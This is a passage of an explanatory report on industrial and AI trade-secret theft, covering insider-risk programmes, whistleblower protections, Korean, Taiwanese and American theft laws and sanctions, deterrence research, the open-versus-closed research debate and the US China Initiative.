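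The usual way to avoid singling out staff by ancestry is to base the rules on conduct. Ding copied files, did undisclosed outside work and had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China. A company could have acted on any of these without considering where he was born. But some conduct is closely related to ancestry. CERT counts suspicious foreign travel among its warning signs, and an engineer with parents in Shanghai will fly there more often than one with parents in Ohio. Travel should therefore count only alongside something more direct, such as unexplained downloads just before a trip. The company should also check whether its alerts fall disproportionately on one group. The task force recommends training analysts in unconscious bias, but this is a weaker safeguard because it does not show whether the rules themselves are fair.

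### Whistleblowers

An employee collecting evidence that a company has hidden a danger can look very much like a thief, because both may open documents outside their own work, contact outsiders and prepare to resign. The US executive order on insider threats, included in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), forbids the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but it does not bind AI companies.

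This worry has already arisen at AI companies. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, a policy it dropped after it became public in 2024. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks publicly, provided they protected trade secrets. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that the company had been unhappy about his memo to the board criticising its security. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal.

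American law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This does not cover disclosures to a newspaper, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at leading developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel.

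An anonymous reporting channel is of little use if the insider-risk team can read the logs and see who used it. The company should keep those logs from the team and give a lawyer outside the team the power to stop an inquiry. A thief could falsely claim to be a whistleblower, but the company can often test the claim by finding out where the files went. The claim is more plausible if the employee sent a few relevant documents to a regulator than if they took thousands of pages of chip designs to a start-up.

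### What governments can add

A company can see its own logs but not a foreign intelligence service's recruitment efforts. The FBI and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, therefore brief companies on how spies approach their staff. The heads of the two agencies spoke to business leaders together in London in 2022. The following year, they and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand published shared security principles for technology start-ups. Such general advice is most useful to small companies without a security department. A warning about a particular employee would help far more, but the agencies may be unable to give one without exposing a source.

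Government investigators also have other work. Nearly a quarter of FBI agents were assigned to immigration enforcement by autumn 2025, according to bureau figures obtained by Senator Mark Warner. That October, MI5's director said the number of people it was investigating over threats from foreign states had risen 35% in a year. Neither figure is specific to trade secrets, but a company that called in 2026 with only a vague suspicion could not count on much of an investigator's time. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists 2026 training on running an insider-threat team, though its job is to help federal agencies.

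Companies can make it easier for the authorities to help by keeping good logs, as Google did in Ding's case, and knowing in advance whom to call.

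## Protected-technology lists, penalties and sanctions

The charges prosecutors can bring for technology theft depend on the country. American prosecutors can choose between ordinary trade-secret theft and economic espionage, and the maximum sentence does not depend on the kind of technology stolen. South Korea and Taiwan publish lists of technologies they consider vital to the country, and punish leaking a listed technology abroad more heavily than other thefts.

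### How a list-based law works

A ministry or government council designates each technology, usually with a short technical description. Bruyas reports that item 19 on Taiwan's list covers chipmaking processes below 14 nanometres and the key gases, chemicals and equipment for them. The holder of a listed technology usually needs government permission to transfer it abroad, and anyone who leaks it abroad commits a more serious offence.

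A list gives engineers some warning about which technologies are protected, and it means prosecutors don't have to argue that a technology matters to the country. Prosecutors still have to prove that the information was secret and that the defendant took it. The wording of these laws has to be precise. In 2013 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down part of a penalty clause in the country's technology-protection law as too unclear, according to Shin & Kim's *Key provision of Korean Industrial Technology Protection Act Declared Unconstitutional*.

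Protected-technology lists suit chipmaking better than AI. An official can set a threshold at 14 nanometres, and an engineer can tell whether a process falls above or below it. A better way of training a language model is much harder to describe without revealing it or covering much of what the industry does. Lists also take time to write. Taiwan published its first one in December 2023, about a year and a half after its legislature passed the law that depends on it.

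### South Korea

South Korea passed its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology in 2006. The industry minister designates national core technologies, and a government committee reviews the choices. The list has more than 70 entries in industries including semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding and cars. One entry covers DRAM processes of 30 nanometres or less, so it covered the 18-nanometre recipe that Samsung lost to CXMT.

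If the government helped pay for the research behind a listed technology, the company needs approval to export it or to sell itself to a foreign buyer. A company that funded its own research has to notify the ministry first, and the ministry can block the export or sale if it sees a threat to national security. In 2021, after a Chinese investment firm agreed to buy the Korean chipmaker Magnachip, the ministry gained power over the sale by adding the company's type of display chip to the list. The deal collapsed that December because the American government also objected.

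These duties give companies a reason to avoid finding out whether they hold a core technology, since a company that holds one is harder to sell. Amendments passed in December 2024 address this. According to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, the authorities can now order a company to have its technology officially assessed, and a company found to hold a core technology must register.

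Someone who leaks a core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025). The Act sets no upper limit on the prison term, so the general maximum of 30 years applies. On 22 July 2025 the maximum fine rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million). A change in what prosecutors must prove may matter more in court, because it makes it harder for an engineer to argue that he only wanted a job. Prosecutors used to have to show that the defendant intended the technology to be used abroad, and the ministry proposed making it enough that the defendant knew it would be, according to *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025).

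Courts have rarely imposed sentences near the maximum. In the CXMT case, one of the most serious the country has had, the two main sentences so far are 5 years and 6 years 4 months. Courts can also suspend sentences of three years or less, so someone who gets the minimum may not go to prison. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, counted 33 first-instance verdicts under the Act in the 2021 court statistics, including 20 acquittals and nine suspended sentences. The sample is small and covers only one year, but it suggests that prosecutors usually struggled to get a conviction at all.

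Sentencing guidelines explain part of the gap. The legal maximum for theft of an ordinary trade secret within South Korea is ten years. Until July 2024 the guidelines recommended eight months to two years for a standard case, and they now recommend ten months to three years, according to Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*. Judges may depart from the guidelines but must give reasons.

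None of these offences requires a link to a foreign government. South Korea's espionage offence used to cover only spying for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. An amendment that took effect on 13 September 2026 extends it to other foreign states and equivalent organisations. Anyone who collects or discloses state secrets under their direction faces at least three years in prison, according to Yoon & Yang's *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026).

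The amendment does not define state secrets. Yoon & Yang, a Korean law firm, expects courts to include commercial technology, but only if it is about as important as a core technology. The firm also warns that a subsidiary's routine technical reports to its foreign headquarters could look like disclosure to a foreign entity. Courts will have to decide whether a company like CXMT, which the Chinese city of Hefei partly owns, counts as an equivalent organisation, and prosecutors will need evidence that someone at the company gave instructions. Prosecutors are likely to still find it easier to bring a typical recruitment case under the older Act.

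### Taiwan

Taiwan's 2022 amendments to its National Security Act created two offences involving national core key technologies. Stealing trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a body that any of them controls carries a prison sentence of five to 12 years. Stealing them for use outside Taiwan carries three to ten years. The maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft is five years. The engineers who gave TSMC's secrets to Tokyo Electron's subsidiary were the first people convicted under the amended law.

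The amendments also moved these cases to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, whose judges are used to technical evidence. Appeals go straight to the Supreme Court. In the Tokyo Electron case, two engineers' sentences became final three months after the verdict, while the case against Kim, the former Samsung department head, took more than two years to produce his latest sentence. Speed matters because a secret may be obsolete in a few years. But defendants lose a second hearing of the facts, which is serious when the minimum sentence is three years.

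Companies are liable too, unless their management did its best to prevent the offence. Judges can exceed the maximum fine when the thief's profit was larger. This addresses a weakness of fixed fines such as South Korea's 6.5 billion won, which would be a large sum for an engineer but a small one for a chipmaker that had saved itself years of development.

### Japan and the European Union

Japan has no equivalent list for theft. Its Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects every trade secret, with up to ten years in prison and a larger fine if the secret is for use abroad. Prosecutors don't have to match a stolen file to a list, but a thief who sells an important chip process faces the same maximum prison term as one who sells a customer database. The government does list technologies that companies need permission to export, and sensitive industries in which foreign investors must give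 notice before buying a stake.

The European Union's 2016 trade-secrets directive gives companies in every member state similar rights to sue but leaves criminal law to each country, so an engineer who copies the same files in two countries can face quite different charges. Germany punishes trade-secret theft with up to three years in prison, or five if the thief knows that someone will use the secret abroad. In May 2025 the Netherlands made it a crime to help a foreign power by passing on sensitive information that is not a state secret, punishable in most cases by up to eight years in prison. That law could apply to someone who took ASML's designs for a foreign government, but not to someone who took them only for a competitor.

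### What prosecutors have to prove

| Offence | Main thing to prove besides the theft | Foreign government needed? | Maximum prison term | When a company is liable | Reach abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, trade-secret theft | Intent to benefit someone else, and to injure the owner or knowledge that it will | No | 10 years | Its staff acted within their jobs, partly to benefit it | Americans, or anyone if part of the offence took place in the US |
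| US, economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | Yes, as beneficiary | 15 years | The same | The same |
| South Korea, core technology | The technology is listed and is for use abroad | No | 30 years (minimum 3) | It failed to take due care | Korean citizens anywhere |
| South Korea, espionage for a foreign state | The information is a state secret | Yes, as director | 30 years (minimum 3) | No general rule | Anyone, anywhere |
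| Taiwan, use abroad | The technology is listed and the thief intends its use outside Taiwan | No | 10 years (minimum 3) | Management did not do its best to prevent it | Taiwanese citizens anywhere |
| Taiwan, theft for a foreign power | The technology is listed and the thief acts for a foreign state or a body it controls | Yes | 12 years (minimum 5) | The same | The same |
| Japan, trade-secret theft | Intent to gain or to harm the owner | No | 10 years | It failed to take due care | Anyone, if the owner does business in Japan |
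| Germany, trade-secret theft | Intent to compete, gain or harm the owner | No | 3 years, or 5 for use abroad | Managers took part or failed to supervise | Anyone, if the owner is based in Germany |

Many cases depend on whether the offence requires a link to a foreign government. Linwei Ding's economic-espionage convictions failed on this point, although his theft convictions stood. His plan to build a company in Shanghai would probably have been enough under a law like Taiwan's, which covers intent to use listed technology abroad, if the United States had a similar list that included Google's technology. The Tokyo Electron defendants could hardly have been convicted under the American espionage section, because the only beneficiary was a private Japanese company.

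If the offence doesn't have to involve a foreign government, the same heavy penalty applies to a leak to a hostile army's supplier and a leak to an ally's toolmaker. Judges can give a lighter sentence for the second, but not one below the minimum. The American approach defines espionage more narrowly and accurately, but results in fewer convictions.

### Sanctions on people the courts cannot reach

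All these laws work only against a person the police can arrest or a company with assets in the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, American law can apply to a theft committed overseas if the offender is an American national or part of the theft took place in the United States. But a charge is little threat to a Chinese investor who never visits the country. Sanctions work without an arrest, because the government forbids its own citizens, banks and companies to deal with the target.

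The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners who have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. Under govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the theft must have happened on or after that date and must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The act doesn't require that a foreign government benefit or that a court find that theft occurred.

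The Act also covers anyone who gave significant financial, material or technological support to the theft, and this provision omits the word "knowingly". The president must impose at least five of 12 measures on a listed company, which range from freezing its property to barring its executives from the country. A listed individual automatically loses access to property in the United States and any right to a visa. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest, and the Act expires in January 2030.

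The United States did not use this sanctions power for three years. On 24 February 2026, the State Department listed Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and two of his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). One of the companies was Operation Zero, a broker that resells hacking tools to customers including the Russian government. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight secret hacking tools. This was nearly a textbook case, because the stolen tools were a kind of weapon and the broker advertised who his customers were.

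#### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

The second use, on 19 October 2026, targeted Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had accepted him: its management company, two funds that invest in yuan, and a partnership connected to them. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, froze any property the five entities have under American jurisdiction and restricted loans to them, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment in their shares or debt, according to its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Companies that already had dealings with them may have until 19 January 2027 to wind these down, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

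These OFAC entries prohibit almost all transactions with Americans. China Money Network (2026) describes the list they are on as one for non-blocking sanctions, which is true of many of its other entries.

According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, and that MiraclePlus had given it seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus replied the next day that it had never invested in Zhisuan, that nobody had contacted it beforehand, and that it was trying to get the sanctions lifted.

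Both accounts may be partly right. *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a legal commentary republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an investment agreement found in the American court file. The agreement, dated 20 November 2023, committed MiraclePlus's second yuan fund to pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7% of Zhisuan. But the Chinese company register has only ever shown one shareholder, Ding. The commentator suggests that the parties signed the deal but never completed it. In that case, MiraclePlus did not own the 7%, and it supported Zhisuan only with a place in its programme and a chance to pitch.

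The dates weaken the State Department's case even if MiraclePlus paid. The jury convicted Ding for uploads he made between May 2022 and April 2023, and only those from 5 January 2023 onwards count under the Act. Zhisuan did not formally exist until October 2023, so it can hardly have taken part, and money promised in November could not have helped with the uploads. The trial judge found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. The government's better argument is that the Act also covers helping someone profit from a theft, as funding a start-up based on stolen documents would. It has not explained its reasoning in enough detail to show which argument it relied on.

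A court might have tested these points in Ding's case, but MiraclePlus was never a party to it. A listed company can ask OFAC to remove it from the list or sue in an American court, though only after the sanctions have taken effect. The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision to acquit Ding of economic espionage, according to ABC News, but the sanctions do not depend on the result.

The direct effect is probably modest. Zhisuan had little business to lose, and the two funds keep most of their assets in China. MiraclePlus's dollar fund is not on the list, although 虎嗅网 expects its American investors and banks to become more cautious. The larger effect may be on other Chinese investors. MiraclePlus has backed more than 500 young companies on standard terms, and programmes of this kind rarely examine a founder's code. If investors can face sanctions over a theft they did not know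 about, they have a reason to ask engineers from American companies where their technology came from, and also a reason to avoid even the honest engineers from those companies.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures", without saying what they would be. In July, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, the ministry had accused the United States of double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to nearly 200 American start-ups that wanted to keep their access to open Chinese models. Chinese law also forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against Chinese companies. A bank with branches in both countries could therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's.

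The Act uses the same definition of a trade secret as the criminal law, so it could cover distillation only if a model's answers, or the reasoning behind them, count as trade secrets. The president would decide that question first, and a court might never rule on it.

### The Entity List

Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List is one of the Act's 12 measures, but the government did not choose it in October. The department can also list companies on its own authority, as it did with the memory maker Fujian Jinhua. Officials from several departments vote on each addition. They must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted or may act against American national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company American goods, software or technology, which the department usually refuses.

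Financial sanctions are the greater threat to an investor, which needs banks and partners, while the Entity List is the greater threat to a chipmaker, which can often borrow at home but cannot easily replace foreign machines. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act does not allow sanctions on imported goods, which makes it weaker against manufacturers. A memory maker listed under the Act for using a stolen manufacturing process could still sell its chips to American customers, unless the government used another power to stop it.

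The Entity List can delay a factory that is waiting for equipment, but it has much less effect on one that is already running, because it does not stop a company from using what it already has. A listing also never settles whether the company is guilty. A court acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, but acquittal does not remove a company from the list. Removal requires a unanimous vote of the same departments.

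### Whether penalties deter

Governments usually justify longer sentences by saying they will deter future thefts. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found consistent evidence that people commit fewer crimes when they are more likely to be caught, but little evidence that lengthening already long sentences has much effect. This is partly because potential offenders discount years in prison that seem distant and unlikely.

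If an engineer puts the chance of a conviction at 5% and expects a five-year sentence, the expected punishment is three months. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction would raise it to six months, but Nagin's review suggests that doubling the chance of conviction would deter more people. This is a reason for a chipmaker to spend on access logs rather than on lobbying for a higher maximum sentence.

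Most of the research Nagin reviewed concerns crimes such as burglary and drunk driving. An engineer with a career and a house has more to lose and plans a theft over months, so longer sentences could be a stronger deterrent. However, a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Nagin's. It found that regular inspections combined with education and cooperation seemed to reduce offending, while the evidence for punishment alone was weak.

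South Korea's figures cannot yet show whether higher fines reduce technology leaks. Police recorded 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, a record, and eight in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). The higher fines took effect on 22 July 2025, after the apparent fall, so they cannot have caused it. Police also began a 100-day crackdown that month, which can raise the number of recorded cases even if thefts are falling.

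Severe penalties can also help indirectly, by persuading defendants to talk. Chen Li-ming had part of his sentence reduced for identifying another of his sources at TSMC, and Jeon received a shorter term for testifying about CXMT. Neither would have had much reason to help if he had faced only a small fine.

Penalties can do little about a thief who has already left the country. Park, accused of copying Samsung's recipe by hand, remains in China despite an Interpol notice. South Korea has an extradition treaty with China, but Chinese officials would have to find him and agree to hand him over. A longer sentence gives a fugitive another reason to stay abroad and keep working for the company that hired him. Governments can sanction that company, but by then it already has the recipe. Prosecutors can still charge accomplices who come home, and colleagues considering the same move may notice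 that Park cannot return.

It is unclear whether harsh laws also discourage companies from reporting thefts. Victims may fear publicity, a long investigation or having to discuss the secret in court. Weak remedies also seem to discourage them. Asia Business Daily's *If Caught as an Industrial Spy, 'Up to 5 Times' Punitive Damages* reported that many Korean victims had given up on lawsuits because awards were low, which is one reason the government raised the maximum award to five times the loss.

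Reporting a theft is riskier for a company whose own employee was the thief, because the company may be fined. Taiwan's court reduced that risk when it suspended Tokyo Electron Taiwan's fine, partly because the company had told investigators about the deleted photographs. A legislature could go further and promise a lower penalty to any company that reports promptly and hands over its records. Investigators would then hear about more thefts, and thieves would have more reason to expect to be reported.

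## Open and closed research environments

Trade-secret law cannot protect what a laboratory has already published. American universities publish most of their results, admit students and visiting scientists from abroad, and let them take what they have learned to their next job. Since the Cold War, some American politicians and security officials have argued that this openness helps rivals that keep their own research closed.

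### The asymmetry argument

Suppose laboratories in one country publish their work, admit foreign researchers and let staff move freely, while a rival country restricts all three. The rival can read the open country's papers, send it students and hire its experienced scientists. The open country can do much less in return, so it gives away more than it learns.

Closing an open country's laboratories to foreigners makes sense only if a rival can turn what it learns there into chips, AI models or weapons, the open country gains little from the foreigners it admits, and restrictions would hurt the rival more than they slow the open country's own research. A country that relies on foreign scientists might lose more by shutting them out than by letting them learn.

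The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* argued that the exchanges benefited the Soviet Union more than the United States. The conservative think tank wanted a bipartisan committee to assess the risks of new scientific exchanges before they began, though it accepted that American specialists learned something useful from their visits.

### The Cold War answer

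The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the American technology the Soviets had acquired. Its panel, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, agreed that more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, and that some Soviet exchange visitors had intelligence assignments.

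In a memorandum printed with the National Academies report, intelligence specialists found no concrete evidence linking academics to particular losses of military technology, though they thought the Soviet intent was clear. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because someone who learns by working in a laboratory may take nothing that an investigator could later find. The panel was most concerned about the know-how that visitors gained from long participation in a project.

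The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the United States should protect itself by staying ahead. It would have restricted university research only when four conditions were met: the technology was developing quickly; it had a direct military use, or was dual-use and involved production techniques; its transfer would soon give the Soviets a significant military benefit; and no country with weaker controls could supply the same thing. The panel thought some work on integrated circuits might qualify, because a campus project could merge into process technology. For such projects it suggested excluding nationals of certain countries from the research but not from classes, and giving the government 60 days to ask for changes to a paper, though the university would still decide whether to publish.

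President Reagan went further towards openness in September 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. This research stays unrestricted unless the government classifies it, and the funding agency should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. The directive has no intermediate category like the one Corson's panel proposed for chips, but it exempts restrictions in existing statutes, including export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the new policy, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole for more controls.

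NSDD-189 does not cover industrial design and production. Google's chip documents, Samsung's DRAM recipe and TSMC's etching data were all closed research under its definition, but people still took them. Restricting universities would not have prevented those thefts.

### The dispute since 2019

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government, returned to the question at the request of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. Its members saw both classified and public evidence. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) describes real problems with Chinese institutions, including one-sided collaborations and researchers who hid their commitments. But the group found the scale of these problems "poorly defined", and it opposed closing off whole fields. It recommended that universities and the NSF treat failure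 to disclose a foreign commitment as they would treat scientific misconduct.

The group reasoned partly that American research depends on foreign students. Between 1995 and 2015, the number of Americans studying computer science full time as graduate students rose from 8,627 to 12,539. The number of international students rose from 7,883 to 45,970, nearly four-fifths of the 2015 total. Excluding them would therefore harm American research, but these figures don't measure how much they pass on to their home countries. JASON later repeated its conclusions in another study. COGR, an association of American research universities, says in published slides that openness is "often of net benefit to national security".

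Congress has been more worried. In November 2019, two weeks before JASON finished, the staff of a Senate committee proposed updating NSDD-189 and adding limited restrictions on fundamental research. JASON rejected that approach as impractical and counterproductive, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cited a warning about "non-traditional collectors", meaning engineers, businesspeople, academics and students who gather information while doing genuine work, often without realising whom they are helping. It also cited a 2022 statement by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. That figure counts investigations rather than proven thefts, and it does not separate universities from companies.

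*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, counted about 1,400 papers published over two years that Pentagon-funded researchers had written with Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions connected to China's defence industry. Writing a paper together is not theft, and anyone can read the result, but the Chinese partners may also have learned things that the papers leave out. This kind of transfer troubled Corson's panel.

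The most widely discussed recent accusation about espionage at a single university appeared in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. *Uncovering Chinese academic espionage at Stanford*, by the students Molloy and Johnson (2025), alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was running a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at the university. They interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and outside experts between July 2024 and April 2025. Most spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, which makes their accounts hard for others to check.

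Molloy and Johnson defined spying as secretly collecting information about enemies or competitors for a government or other organisation. Under that definition, a student who reports on a colleague's unpublished experiment could be a spy even if the experiment was not secret. In its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025), Stanford University said that it does no classified or secret research, consults federal law enforcement and was looking into the article's claims. Doing no secret research limits what a spy could take, but getting an unpublished AI training method a few months early can still be valuable. Pressure on students to inform on each other would also be harmful, even if no technology were transferred.

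### What China restricts

China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The law does not define those interests precisely, so a foreign scientist cannot easily tell whether an ordinary dataset is safe to take home. Under a 2024 revision of the state secrets law, people with access to secrets need permission to travel abroad and remain under restrictions for a time after leaving the job. In 2023, China's main academic database cut foreign universities' access to some of its collections.

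Limits on AI staff have been less formal. Press reports in early 2025 said that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports. Such measures make it difficult for a foreign company to hire a Chinese team the way CXMT hired Samsung's engineers.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft applied to installing restricted models abroad, but not to letting foreigners use them through a website or app. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

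Secrecy can also make it harder for China to attract researchers. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitate to commit to China. It also argues that broad American barriers would drive some of them there anyway. The rules could also put off Chinese scientists working abroad, who might not want an employer to hold their passports.

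### American secrecy and Chinese openness in AI

In commercial AI, the leading American developers are more secretive than their Chinese competitors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and a month later the model led an independent index of open-weight models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

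Other developers can examine these models' internal design and train them further. The releases usually leave out the training data and much of the know-how used to prepare it, so they are less open than a good scientific paper, which should let someone else repeat the work. American developers can still learn much more about the inside of these models than Chinese developers can legitimately learn about the inside of Claude or GPT, even if some of these models were partly distilled from American ones.

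The difference probably has more to do with market position than with political systems. A company that is behind can attract customers and outside developers by giving its model away, but a leader that did the same would lose its main advantage. OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in 2025, when it faced competition from free Chinese ones. Alibaba, long a prominent publisher of open models, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, which it said rivalled the best American models. If Chinese developers catch up, they may publish less.

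China's draft export controls would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source software, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. So the argument that one country is more open than the other has to be made separately for each kind of research. American universities are more open than Chinese ones, but an American AI researcher can learn more from DeepSeek's papers than a Chinese researcher can from anything OpenAI has published about its best models.

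### The China Initiative

The United States has once tried to police open research on a large scale. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, the day the charges against UMC and Fujian Jinhua became public. According to a Justice Department description reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the programme was meant to find and prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and to protect critical infrastructure from threats through foreign investment and supply chains.

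Prosecutors soon turned to universities. In many cases they accused the scientist of hiding a Chinese job, grant or contract from an American funding agency, rather than of stealing anything. Officials called these "research integrity" cases. The Justice Department argued that the concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research. An undisclosed contract can matter, for instance if it requires a scientist to set up a copy of the laboratory in China or give a Chinese university the rights to a discovery. But failure to disclose does not show that any of this happened.

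MIT Technology Review reviewed the court records in December 2021 and found 77 cases. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity. The focus had shifted over time toward research integrity, which accounted for 16 of the 31 cases brought in 2020. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent. According to AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*, about three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction by then, though some were still pending.

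The prosecutions of academics were a particularly weak defence against espionage. ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, from a society of biochemists, notes that the government conceded in November 2020 that it had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting scientists accused of hiding military service on their visa applications. Law360's *'Overheated'* reported that litigation documents revealed disagreement inside the FBI about whether to prosecute them.

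In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after arresting him. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas.

Prosecutors did win some cases. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in December 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and failing to report income from a Chinese university. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that some of the programme's convictions involved clear economic espionage and technology theft. Cases like that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal jet-engine technology from American companies, did not depend on policing universities' paperwork.

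### The case against Anming Hu

The first academic to go to trial was Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian who studied nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. The FBI began investigating him in 2018 because it suspected him of economic espionage and of secretly belonging to a Chinese talent programme. Both suspicions proved unfounded. During the trial, the FBI admitted that it had watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

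The investigation eventually focused on a law in which Congress had barred NASA from spending funds on collaboration with China or Chinese-owned companies. Hu had contracts with the Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 for each month he worked, and he was expected to work at least two months a year. He had not listed this work on his university's disclosure forms. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and making false statements, alleging that he had hidden the job to get NASA funding.

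Thomas (2021), in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*, explains why the case against Hu failed. The university's form gave payments over $10,000 as an example of what to disclose, and two months' pay in Beijing would have come to $9,400. While preparing an application, Hu had told contacts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory about his collaborations in China. They and university officials removed the references because these would have broken NASA's rules. Some of the paperwork also suggested that the rules did not apply to university staff or fundamental research.

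The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and the government planned to retry Hu. In September the judge, Thomas Varlan, acquitted him of every charge. Varlan found no evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA. He also ruled that the alleged scheme was not wire fraud in any case, because NASA had received the research it paid for. The agent who led the investigation had acknowledged that he had little experience with research grants or university conflict-of-interest rules.

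By then Hu had lost his job. His arrest in February 2020 had left him unable to renew his permission to work in the United States, and the university fired him that October but later rehired him.

Shortly before Hu's acquittal, 177 Stanford faculty members signed an open letter asking the Justice Department to end the China Initiative. The Stanford Review published a criticism of the letter. Two of the letter's organisers replied there, in *Stanford Professors Respond to the Review on DOJ's China Initiative*, that the criticism and the programme rested on the same misunderstanding of how academic research works. Hu's case supports their argument, at least on the rules for grants.

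The US Justice Department dropped the China Initiative's name in February 2022 after a review and returned to the initiative's original emphasis on economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to the engineering-education magazine ASEE Prism (2022). The department continued to investigate Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and other countries.

### What the crackdown did to research

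Several groups of economists and political scientists have tried to measure the harm to American research. This is difficult mainly because Chinese science was improving rapidly at the same time, and then the pandemic disrupted everyone's work. A simple comparison of American research before and after 2018 would not separate these effects.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which began asking universities about undisclosed foreign funding in 2018. They compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

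$$E = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

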